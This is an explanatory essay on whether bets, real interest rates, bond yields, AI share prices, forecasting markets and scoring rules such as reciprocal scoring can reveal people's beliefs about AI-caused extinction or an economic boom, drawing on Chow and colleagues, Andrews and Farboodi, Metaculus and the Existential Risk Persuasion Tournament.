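The bettors could also stake a fraction of whatever the loser owns when the bet settles. Under logarithmic utility, losing 1% of his wealth hurts the loser equally whether he is rich or poor, assuming he consumes in proportion to it, so expecting to be rich if he loses gives him no reason to take the bet lightly. The winner's gain depends on how rich the loser is relative to her. If AI makes the loser ten times as rich and halves the winner's income, the payment will be 20 times as large relative to her income as it would have been without those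 changes. The loser might hide some of his wealth, though, and the more he has gained, the stronger his incentive to do so.

These stakes are useful to a winner in a boom, but not to one who is dead or who, like Kokotajlo, needed them before the point of no return.

### Staking a reputation

The stake can be a public admission by the loser that he was wrong, which transfers no wealth. This could still matter to a winner who has become too rich to care about $5,000, since people would still want recognition however rich they became. It also doesn't require a sound currency. But the loser gives up little if nobody notices the admission, so its value as evidence depends on what he stands to lose.

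Suppose a forecaster gains attention worth 50 units to her by predicting that AI will cause a disaster before a certain date, and would suffer embarrassment that she counts as a loss of 100 units if no disaster happened by then. If she thinks the disaster is 60% likely, she expects to lose 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, which is less than she gains, so she would make the prediction. She wouldn't make it if she thought the disaster was only 5% likely, because she would expect to lose 95. An onlooker can therefore learn something about her beliefs from her willingness to make the prediction. But if there is an even chance that the audience will forget it, her expected losses fall to 20 and 47.5. Both are less than 50, so she would make the prediction whether she believed it or not.

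A clear date and test, and an audience that keeps records, make the loser's mistake harder to deny or forget. The loser must also value the name he used to make the prediction. Medlock used a pseudonym, but Quartz reported that the account had about 83,000 followers, so he would have lost an audience by abandoning it. Someone who opened an account to make one prediction could abandon it without losing anything.

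Srinivasan's loss shows that someone can pay a large sum without admitting error. He conceded the bet but stood by the warning behind it, writing in a post that Today in the Markets reproduces, "I just burned a million to tell you they're printing trillions". Losing a bet can be a way to advertise a message. To prevent this, the parties could agree beforehand on the exact statement the loser will publish. Barnett's concession over the AI benchmarks was more informative than the money he owed, because he explained which thresholds he had misjudged and how far his forecasts had moved.

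Reputation works as a stake for only one side of a bet on extinction. A pessimist who names a date gains attention now and suffers embarrassment later if the world survives, much as in a prepaid bet. An optimist who is wrong suffers no embarrassment, because everyone will be dead. Caplan's long record of winning is therefore at risk in his bet with Karnofsky, which he could lose in a booming economy, but not in his bets with Yudkowsky and Colbourn.

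## Do interest rates and asset prices reveal what investors expect?

People put a price on future money every day without arranging a bet. Someone who lends to the American government for thirty years gives up money now for money later, and she would want a high interest rate if she expected to be dead or very rich by then. Lenders and borrowers agree on the rate today, while money is still useful.

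Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023 that real interest rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. They developed the argument later that year in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

### Why extinction and riches have the same effect

Someone who expects to be dead in ten years has no use for savings after that, and someone who expects to be rich has little use for them. Both have reason to save less and borrow more now. If many people did this, the supply of loans would fall and demand for them would grow, which would raise the real interest rate.

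Suppose a person saves one unit of consumption this year and gets back 1 + r units next year, where r is the real interest rate. Let ρ be her impatience, δ the chance that everyone dies during the year, and g the growth of her consumption. Let γ measure how quickly extra consumption loses value as she gets richer, so that an extra unit next year is worth (1 + g)^−γ as much as one today. She has no reason to save more or less when:

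1 = (1 + r) × (1 − δ) / [(1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ]

When the rates are small, this is roughly:

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

Economists call this equation without δ the Ramsey rule, after the same Frank Ramsey who proposed measuring beliefs by choices. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and g at 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. A yearly extinction risk of 3% raises it to 6%, but so would growth of 5% a year with no extinction risk, so an observer can't tell from the rate alone whether people expect possible extinction or faster growth. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as growth of 30% a year, which would raise the rate to 31% if there were no extinction risk.

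The same reasoning about k, the relative value of money, applies to a bond that pays $1 in thirty years whatever happens. If an event has probability p, the bond is worth 1 − p + pk times what it would be worth if the event had no chance of happening. A 15% chance of extinction, where k is 0, lowers the bond's price by 15%, and so does a 20% chance of a boom where k is 1/4. Either would add a little over half a percentage point to the yearly interest rate.

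A collapse that people survive has the opposite effect, because they would badly need their savings afterwards. The two effects could cancel, as they could in Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, so investors who thought both a boom and a collapse were possible might accept an ordinary interest rate.

### What investors seemed to expect in 2022

The American 30-year real interest rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4%. At that rate, a lender gets back about 30% of the purchasing power she lent.

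Chow and colleagues calculated how much higher the American interest rate would have been if investors believed various forecasts. They assumed transformative AI would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise economic growth from 1.8% to 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
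| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The chance of extinction hardly matters in this model. With the 45% forecast, raising it from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because twenty years of 30% growth would make people 190 times as rich, so an extra dollar would be almost worthless to them. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years, because real rates in their data had never gone above 5%.

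The conclusion depends on whether real rates respond to expected growth in practice, as they do in the model. In data from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that when professional forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average. But changes in these forecasts explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. The researchers also dropped cases where the growth forecast moved by more than half a point between consecutive surveys, so their results offer little basis for predicting the effect of a jump to 30% growth. Other economists, using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, have found a weak or even negative relationship.

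There is no past human extinction to test, so the best available evidence comes from people who learn that they will live longer or shorter lives than they thought. When new AIDS drugs lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the claim that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but it doesn't show how large any effect on world interest rates would be.

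### Higher real rates by late 2026

By 23 November 2026, the 30-year US real rate had reached 3.19%, twice its level at the end of 2022, and the ten-year real rate was 2.78%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on a German financial site. Four days earlier, the US Treasury had sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a rate of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002.

Inflation is a more obvious cause of the rise in interest rates than AI is. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October and that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate in December. The 30-year rate was 2.75% in March, when Halperin was interviewed for Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He said rates had probably risen since the pandemic because of monetary policy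 and the fight against inflation. He thought they were still far below what they would be if investors believed what people in San Francisco believe about AI.

He added that AI companies were probably pushing rates up by borrowing to build data centres, and mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion. A company might borrow for this even if it expected only ordinary profits, so AI can raise interest rates without anyone expecting a transformation.

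An observer has to know what the rate would be without AI to work out how much of the 3.19% reflects fear of extinction or hope of riches. The table uses three possible figures for that rate, on the assumption that any difference from 3.19% comes entirely from the chance that money will be worthless in thirty years because everyone is either dead or extremely rich.

| 30-year real rate without AI | Where the figure comes from | Implied chance that money is worthless by 2056 |
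|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | Model of Chow and colleagues | 11% |
| 1.6% | Actual rate at the end of 2022 | 37% |
| 0.7% | Average rate in 2022 | 52% |

The wide range makes the 30-year rate a poor guide to whether investors expect a transformation by the middle of the century. The ten-year rate is more informative about short timelines. It was also 1.6% at the end of 2022. Even if AI explained the whole rise to 2.78%, the implied chance that money would be worthless by 2036 would be only 11%. The claim that markets reject timelines of under ten years therefore still describes investors' beliefs fairly well.

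### Whose expectations set the rate?

A few people could be right about AI without affecting interest rates much. If those who expect extinction own 2% of the world's bonds and sell them all, the owners of the other 98% will probably need only a small discount to buy them.

Chow and colleagues reply that a mistake this large would be too profitable for traders to ignore. They estimated that a three-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would cut the value of American government bonds by at least $1 trillion, so anyone who foresaw the rise could make a fortune by betting against the bonds. This argument is strong for slow changes that people will eventually notice, but weaker for sudden extinction, because traders profit only if prices move while they are alive.

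The Ramsey rule also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. If AI enriched the owners of capital and ended most wages, workers would have good reason to save more beforehand. Chow and colleagues answer that investors influence rates in proportion to their wealth, so the desire of the future rich to spend early would outweigh workers' desire to save. They also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone.

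The economist Caleb Maresca has built a model in which the workers' effect on interest rates outweighs that of investors who get richer. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. A safe bond is most attractive to people who would be poorer after the transformation, such as the worker in the earlier example whose k was 2. If these people are the buyers, the interest rate reflects their k rather than that of the investor who becomes ten times as rich.

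Yet Maresca's earlier model gives the opposite result. In it, households race to acquire wealth before AI arrives, which pushes one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race. Borrowers have to offer high rates because households are reluctant to part with capital that will give them control of AI systems. Both models are coherent, so even the direction of the effect depends on who gains from AI and what wealth will buy.

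Growth also might not make extra money less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really a single thing. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point from Philip Trammell, who showed that if growth keeps bringing new goods that people want, an extra dollar can stay as useful as ever. Expecting such growth would not give people a reason to save less. This does not affect the argument about extinction, because people cannot use new goods after they die.

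### Bond yields around new AI models

If investors think AI might transform the economy, bond prices should move when they learn something new about it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this with American government bonds. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. *Yields*, the interest rates that buyers earn at current prices, fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds and were still lower six weeks later, although on the simple argument impressive models should have raised them.

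To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the releases with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of different bonds they tested, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days before and after a release. Over 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, above the usual 5% cutoff for ruling out chance.

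The pattern was clearer when the releases were split by how the Metaculus forecast moved. Around 17 releases, the median forecast date for general AI moved closer, and yields fell significantly over both periods. Around the other 13, the date moved further away, and yields did not change significantly. In a third test, the 15-day fall in yields was also larger when the forecast date had moved closer by more.

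At face value, investors seem to have reacted to faster AI progress by expecting less growth or by worrying less that money would become worthless. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. If every release had the average effect, that estimate would have fallen by 2.9 points in total. It is very hard to believe that investors put the chance at 2.9% a year or more before ChatGPT came out, as this would require, since that is about 59% over thirty years.

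Andrews and Farboodi also test whether a change in the probability that money becomes worthless could fully explain the changes in bond prices. They compare an ordinary bond with an inflation-linked bond that matures on the same day. Both bonds are worth nothing if money has become worthless by then, so a change in that probability alone would change both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio the same. The ratio did change for longer-term bonds, so investors must also have changed their expectations about outcomes in which money keeps some value.

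The fall in yields would fit Maresca's explanation that the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose from AI, or the idea that AI makes the rich richer and they save most of what they gain. Yields might also have fallen because growth would make it easier for the American government to repay its debts, but the price of insurance against an American default showed no consistent pattern around the releases. None of these explains why disappointing models didn't raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those models may have been mildly good news, since forecasters became slightly more confident on average that human-level AI would arrive by 2040.

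These results are somewhat uncertain because 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the periods overlap. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 may also have affected yields, though leaving out any single date makes little difference. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields rose around the release of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the combined effect of AI news may be smaller. Real rates also rose over these years overall, despite the falls around releases. The study of the 30 dates gives fairly good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but no evidence that they fear extinction more when a better model appears.

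### What an AI share is worth

A high share price for an AI company does not by itself show how likely investors think a boom is, because the price also depends on how much they would value money in a boom. Suppose a share will pay $500 if AI transforms the economy and $50 if it does not, and every investor gives the transformation a 10% chance. The table shows what the share is worth to different investors, ignoring interest, and what chance of transformation an onlooker who assumed a k of 1 would infer from that price.

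| Investor after the transformation | k | Value of the share to her | Chance the onlooker infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as rich | 2 | $145 | 21% |
| As rich as before | 1 | $95 | 10% |
| Four times as rich | 1/4 | $57.50 | 1.7% |
| Ten times as rich | 0.1 | $50 | 0% |

The first investor pays more than the $95 she expects to receive because the share insures her against losing her income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) proposes this as an explanation for the high prices of AI shares. In its model, investors fear an AI boom that would take away much of their consumption. They can't buy the private AI capital that would gain most from the boom, so they pay extra for the AI shares they can buy. A high share price could then reflect fear as much as enthusiasm. The paper doesn't measure how much of any share's price comes from fear. AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface.

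A boom might not raise stock prices overall. If company profits and everyone's consumption both quadruple, and γ is 1, each dollar of profit is worth a quarter as much, so the two changes cancel. If γ is 2, each dollar is worth a sixteenth as much, so expecting the boom would make shares less valuable today. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction to the model releases in either the S&P 500 or the shares of Nvidia, which makes AI chips.

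It also matters which companies investors can buy shares in and whether investors can keep their profits. Chow and colleagues pointed out that a privately held company might develop transformative AI, or that a government might seize the company that did. They also mentioned OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI has since dropped.

The possibility of extinction makes the price still harder to interpret. If the investor whose k is 1 raised her estimate of the chance of extinction from zero to 20%, she would still value the share at $95 as long as she also raised her estimate of the chance of the transformation from 10% to about 12%. Someone who saw only the price could not tell that she now thought extinction was much more likely.

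Some pessimists say they acted on their beliefs by buying Nvidia shares and got rich. Strange Loop Canon's essay *You can't really bet on doom* replies that they bet on AI becoming important, not deadly. An optimist who expected AI to cure cancer would have bought the same shares.

### Betting against the market

A pessimist who thinks interest rates are too low can *short* long-term bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later. She gains if rates rise, because bond prices then fall. Chow and colleagues recommended this to anyone who believes in short timelines, and noted that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written about taking such a position. They estimated that a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points. The rule of thumb behind that estimate overstates the loss from so large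 a change. A bond that makes a single payment in twenty years would lose about 44% if its rate rose from 1.6% to 4.6%.

She could still run out of money before she is proved right. Suppose she has $10,000 and shorts $30,000 of such bonds when the rate is 3.2%. If the rate falls to 1.7%, their price rises by about 34%, and her loss would be about $10,200, which is more than she has. Her broker would close the position before then, so she would gain nothing if rates later soared. A move of this size is quite possible, since the 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points in 2022. A smaller position would be safer but would move the price less, which is one reason a few confident traders may be unable to correct a market.

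Andrews and Farboodi's results make this trade look worse. If yields tend to fall when AI progress is faster than expected, she would lose money just as events seemed to confirm her forecast. But someone who shorted long inflation-linked bonds at the end of 2022 and held on would have profited when their price later fell. If inflation caused the whole fall, that profit would be no evidence that she was right about AI.

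Shorting shares is an even less suitable way to bet on sudden extinction. Suppose a share would be worth $100 if survival were certain, but trades at $99 because other investors put the chance of extinction at 1%. A pessimist who puts it at 60% shorts the share. If the danger passes, the share rises to $100 and she loses $1. If extinction happens, she can't use her winnings, as in the simple bet on extinction. She therefore has a 40% chance of losing $1 and no chance of a usable gain, which is an expected loss of 40 cents.

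She can profit only if other investors become frightened before any extinction. If they also came to think extinction 60% likely, the share would fall to $40, and she could buy it back and spend the $59 she had made. Like the traders who bought end-of-the-world insurance in 2007, she would be betting that other people would become afraid. Swapping shares for bonds wouldn't help her, because extinction would make both worthless.

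The essay on Strange Loop Canon questions the pessimists' assumption that nobody else will be persuaded until it is too late. If people will see warning signs, a trader who acts early could make a lot of money, and one with a few million dollars could pay a bank to design a security linked to an AI collapse. The author initially doubted the pessimists' excuse for not betting, but came to accept that someone who expects doom without warning has no bet available.

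Chow and colleagues think that refusing to short bonds for this reason requires believing both that AI will take over extremely fast and that investors are bad at noticing what is coming. But someone who wants the money to prevent the catastrophe could also refuse if she expected a slower takeover in which investors became frightened only after Kokotajlo's point of no return.

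## Can forecasts of extinction be rewarded without a bet on extinction?

Bond and share prices depend on so much besides extinction that it seems simpler to ask people about it directly. Metaculus, where forecasters give probabilities and earn points for accuracy, has done so since 2017, when jzima posted the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). By November 2025 about 1,700 people had answered, and their combined forecast was 1%. The table compares this with related forecasts on the site, including Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*

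| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will humans go extinct before 2100? | 1% | about 1,700 | November 2025 |
| Will the population fall by at least 10% within any five years by 2100? | 35% | 413 | November 2025 |
| If it falls below 400 million by 2100, will extinction follow within 20 years? | 22% | 44 | November 2025 |
| Will humans be extinct five years after AGI? | 1% | 70 | October 2024 |

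Anyone who forecasts for the reward has a reason to give a low number whatever she believes, so the first row may not reflect the crowd's honest opinion.

### Why "yes" should cost almost nothing

The problem is clearest in a market that uses real money. Suppose a "yes" contract pays $1 if humans go extinct before 2100 and a "no" contract pays $1 if they don't. The market creates one of each whenever two buyers together pay $1. A trader who wants only the payout shouldn't pay anything for "yes", for the same reason that a pessimist should refuse a simple bet on extinction. If she would otherwise save her money, and we ignore interest, she should buy "no" at any price below $1. The price of "yes" should therefore be close to zero whether traders think the chance of extinction is 1% or 60%.

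Interest makes the price even less informative. At a real rate of 2%, a dollar in 2100 is worth about 24 cents today, so if the market pays no interest on stakes, nobody should pay more than 24 cents for "no". Since nobody wants "yes", the two payments can't add up to $1 and there should be no trade. Anyone who buys "yes" must want something other than the final payout, such as the chance to sell the contract to someone more frightened.

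A market could instead pay the pessimist first. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) describes a contract on whether a man called Bob is immortal, which pays $1 immediately and obliges the holder to return it if Bob dies. A similar contract on extinction would pay $1 now and require the holder to return it in 2100 if people were still alive. But this is a prepaid bet in tradable form, and most of its price would be interest. At a real rate of 2%, even someone certain that humanity will survive could pay 76 cents for it, because the other 24 cents, invested today, would grow to the dollar she must return in 2100.

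Metaculus forecasters stake no money, so they lose no interest on it, but their points have the same fault as the "yes" contract. If humanity survives, whoever gave extinction the lowest probability gets the most points, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to award any. For this reason, one forecaster commented, half joking, that people should give the lowest possible answer.

Points are worth so little, however, that a mild wish to be honest or helpful can outweigh them. On another Metaculus question, 71 people forecast when the last human would die if AI caused extinction before 2300, with a median answer of July 2046. No human could score that question, so they must have had a reason other than points to answer it. The forecasts for five years after AGI also suggest that many people ignore the incentive. Their median was 1% and their mean 13.2%. If the site gave every forecast equal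 weight, the half above the median must have averaged about 26%. The low answers are harder to interpret, because a sincere optimist and a pessimist collecting points can both answer 1%.

*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Metaculus forecasts seem to contradict each other. At the time, the site put extinction before 2100 at 0.3%. Its questions about catastrophes implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%, or 3.66% by the site's other method of combining forecasts. These figures are consistent only if between 2.5% and 8% of such collapses would end in extinction by 2100. Yet the forecasters in the third row of the table put the chance of extinction after a collapse of about that size at 22%. Different people answered at different times, so the mismatch doesn't prove that anyone was forecasting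 to earn points. But we would expect this pattern if they were, because someone who survived a collapse could still enjoy having been right.

### Paying for an accurate probability

Organisers of forecasting contests usually reward people with a *scoring rule*, a formula that sets the payment from the forecaster's stated probability and what happens. Under the *quadratic rule*, someone who gives an event a probability of r might receive:

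$100 × [1 − (1 − r)²] if it happens
$100 × (1 − r²) if it does not

A forecaster who says 20% gets $36 if the event happens and $96 if it doesn't. Suppose she really believes the probability is p. Raising r slightly increases her payment in proportion to 1 − r if the event happens, and reduces it in proportion to r if it doesn't. Her best answer is where the two effects balance:

p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r

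This gives r = p, so she does best by saying what she believes. The Brier score, which many forecasting contests use, is a version of this rule.

The proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases. If k is its relative value when the event happens, the left side becomes pk(1 − r), and the balance is at:

r / (1 − r) = k × p / (1 − p)

The odds she reports are her true odds multiplied by k. Tsakas (2025) derives this result in *Belief identification by proxy*, and it matches the break-even formula for a bet. If she thinks a boom is 50% likely and her k is 1/4, she should report 20%. If her k is 2, she should report 67%. For extinction, k is 0, so she should report zero.

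Tsakas explains that nearly all the usual methods of eliciting beliefs have this fault, because choosing what to report amounts to choosing one bet from a menu. Some researchers pay in lottery tickets instead of cash, so that a forecaster who dislikes risk has no reason to misreport her belief. That doesn't help here, because a prize won after extinction is as useless as cash.

A larger reward gives forecasters more reason to understate the risk. If the pessimist who puts extinction at 60% reports this honestly under the rule above, she receives $36 less if people survive than if she had reported zero. She thinks survival has a 40% chance, so honesty costs her $14.40 on average. She might well accept that loss to tell the truth, but if the organisers multiplied the payments by 10,000, honesty would cost her $144,000. An unpaid survey could therefore produce more honest answers about extinction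 than a generous prize. The incentive to understate the risk is also much stronger for pessimists. An optimist who puts extinction at 1% gives up only about one cent by saying so under the $100 rule, so paying everyone would pull the combined forecast down.

### Asking a question in which she has no stake

Tsakas has a way to remove k from the answers when money keeps some value in every outcome. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological disease and may recover within a year. Like Mr. Smith, whose wife faced an operation, she would value extra money much more if her husband recovered.

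Suppose the husband joins a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife knows these odds but not which treatment he received. A researcher asks her how likely it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he stays paralysed. She answers 0.80 and 0.40. The researcher uses a scoring rule to pay her for the first answer only if he recovers, and for the second only if he doesn't. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which treatment he had, so every dollar she could be paid for a given answer is worth the same to her. She therefore does best by answering honestly.

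Let x be her overall probability that he recovers. Her two answers must average out to the known 50% chance of the drug:

0.80x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.50

This gives x = 0.25. She thinks that if he recovers, there is a 20% chance that he had the placebo, so the chance that he has the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Dividing by the 50% chance of the placebo gives a 10% chance that he recovers if he has the placebo. Since the placebo does nothing, this is also the chance of recovery she would have given him without the trial, which is what the researcher wanted to know.

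In Tsakas's example, she would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would wrongly conclude that she thought recovery 90% likely. Given her actual belief, a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, so the quadratic rule would also have led her to report 90%.

The method needs a variable that has known odds and is correlated with the outcome. One of the variable's results, like the placebo, must give her no information about the outcome, and she must have no stake in the variable once the outcome is known. Tsakas compares this to the search for an instrumental variable, as in the study of Luxembourg pensions, because the researcher can choose a variable that makes the unproven assumptions believable.

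If no suitable variable exists, Tsakas shows how to make one from other people's predictions. For a bet on a fourfold economic boom, a researcher could put a green ball in an urn for each expert who predicts the boom and a red ball for each who doesn't, then add balls that represent no one's prediction, half of them green and half red. The researcher draws a green ball and tells the forecaster that half the green balls represent experts' predictions. He then asks her how likely it is that this ball represents one if the boom happens, and how likely if it doesn't.

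Suppose she answers 2/3 and 3/7. The same arithmetic gives the boom a 30% chance now that she has seen the ball, and a 20% chance if the ball was meaningless, so her own belief is 20%. If her k is 1/4, she cares a quarter as much about the payment for the first answer, but her best answer is still the honest one. The researcher can quadruple that payment to make up for this. Under the quadratic rule, she would have reported 5.9% instead of 20%.

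If extinction occurs, the payment for the first answer is worth nothing to her, so increasing it would not restore her interest. The researcher can still rely on her answer about the world that survives. Suppose that answer is 0.40 and the known figure is again 0.50. The table shows what he would infer from different answers to the first question.

| Her answer for the case of extinction | Belief in extinction the researcher would infer |
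|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.80 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 100% |

The method depends on the answer she has no reason to think about. The researcher could look at the ball and pay her today, regardless of what later happens to the world, but then her best answer would be 0.50, which he already knew. The table also shows that the method needs careful answers even when money keeps its value, because changing an answer from 0.70 to 0.60 doubles the inferred belief.

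### Paying forecasters to predict each other

An organiser who wants to pay for forecasts of extinction needs a reward that doesn't depend on whether extinction happens. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes dividing good forecasters into separate groups and paying each forecaster for coming close to the median forecast of another group. The organiser can pay within days, so forecasters can spend the money whatever they expect to happen by 2100.

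Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why rewarding people for guessing each other's guesses can lead to the truth. If each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. With no effort they would say zero, with a quick search 100 million, and after serious work 500 million. They win a prize only if all three agree. They could settle on any of the three numbers, since nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they have to do it too in order to win. This assumes that everyone who works seriously on the question expects the others to reach the same answer, which is doubtful for extinction.

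Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the method could fail. Forecasters might expect the others to be biased and copy that bias, withhold evidence that the others don't have, be lazy, or collude with a friend in another group. The remedies include choosing people with good records, keeping the groups anonymous and making them large. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it can expect the other group to take it into account.

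They tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. A second competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of 17 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A third entered a random draw, so accuracy did not affect their chances of winning. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. The first two were statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which also accounted for forecasters' uncertainty, the first group did slightly better than the second.

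The trial is good evidence that people work about as hard to match a panel as to match reality. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction, because the panel was itself competing for accuracy prizes on questions that would be resolved within weeks. Forecasters who tried to match the panel were therefore trying to match people who were predicting the real outcome for a reward, and a panel on extinction can't be rewarded that way.

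### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The method's main use on extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, describes two groups of participants, experts on the various dangers and superforecasters. There were 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters, and 172 questions on threats including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers rewarded people for persuading others, forecasting nearer events and guessing what other participants would say.

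The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. The superforecasters' median estimate for when humanity would die out was the year 15,000, and the experts' was 6261.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments, yet neither side persuaded the other much. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how dangerous other participants thought AI would be in the long run. The paper suggests that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. That may be right, but someone who finds an argument convincing will naturally expect others to find it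 convincing too, so misjudging what others think about AI isn't evidence of being wrong about AI.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

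Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant correlation with views on extinction. The short-term results therefore don't help a reader decide whether to trust the 1% or the 6%. More questions will be settled in 2030, but they too concern events well short of extinction.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The early results show how reciprocal scoring can pay a more accurate forecaster less. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. If the organisers had applied the quadratic rule to each forecast's distance from the superforecasters' figure, a participant who had said 60% would have earned about $67 out of $100, and one who had said 2.3% would have earned the full $100. Under an ordinary quadratic rule, which scores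 forecasts against the outcome, the first would have collected $84 in July 2025 and the second about $5. Ordinary scoring corrects a shared error once the outcome is known, but it cannot do so after extinction.

A forecaster who expects the others to be wrong has to choose between reporting her own view and reporting theirs. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, she cares about both the truth and the prize, so she reports an average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say, weighted by how much she cares about each goal. If the pessimist believes 60%, expects the others to say 1% and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, she reports 6.9%. Karger and colleagues avoid this conflict by assuming that everyone's evidence is right on average, which gives her no reason to expect the others to differ from her, but people who disagree about AI do expect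 others to differ from them.

Even without a shared error, people can fail to combine what they know if they exchange only probabilities. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely explanations, only one of which can be true. One expert has ruled out the second explanation and another has ruled out the third, so each gives the first a probability of one half. Together, their evidence proves the first explanation. But if each assumes that the other has ruled out the same explanation, they will see that they agree and both stay at one half.

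Osipov and Osipov propose a play-money market with a chat in which traders share their reasons. When trading ends, a random draw decides the winners, with odds set by the final price, so if "yes" finishes at 30%, it has a 30% chance of paying out. The organisers can then hand out real rewards without knowing the true answer. A trader with a good argument can buy "yes", publish the argument and profit when the price rises, so she has a reason to explain her view.

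This works only if the other traders respond to good arguments. If everyone expects "yes" to finish at a given price, whether 1% or 60%, a contract bought at that price breaks even. A trader who is right about extinction but can't persuade the others will lose money by buying "yes", just as she would lose under reciprocal scoring.

### Leaving the answer to later judges

A market could pay out according to the opinion of later judges, who will know more than today's forecasters. The Manifold market *If humanity survives to 2100* does this. Its creator plans a poll in 2100 that will ask philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and perhaps superintelligences what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. The price was 38% in September 2025.

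A trader in this market is betting on what the judges will say, and the judges may be wrong. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh make a similar point about markets on claims with no fixed way of settling them, where traders often end up predicting whether someone will prove the claim. The wait until 2100 also weakens the incentive for anyone who expects to die of ordinary causes before then.

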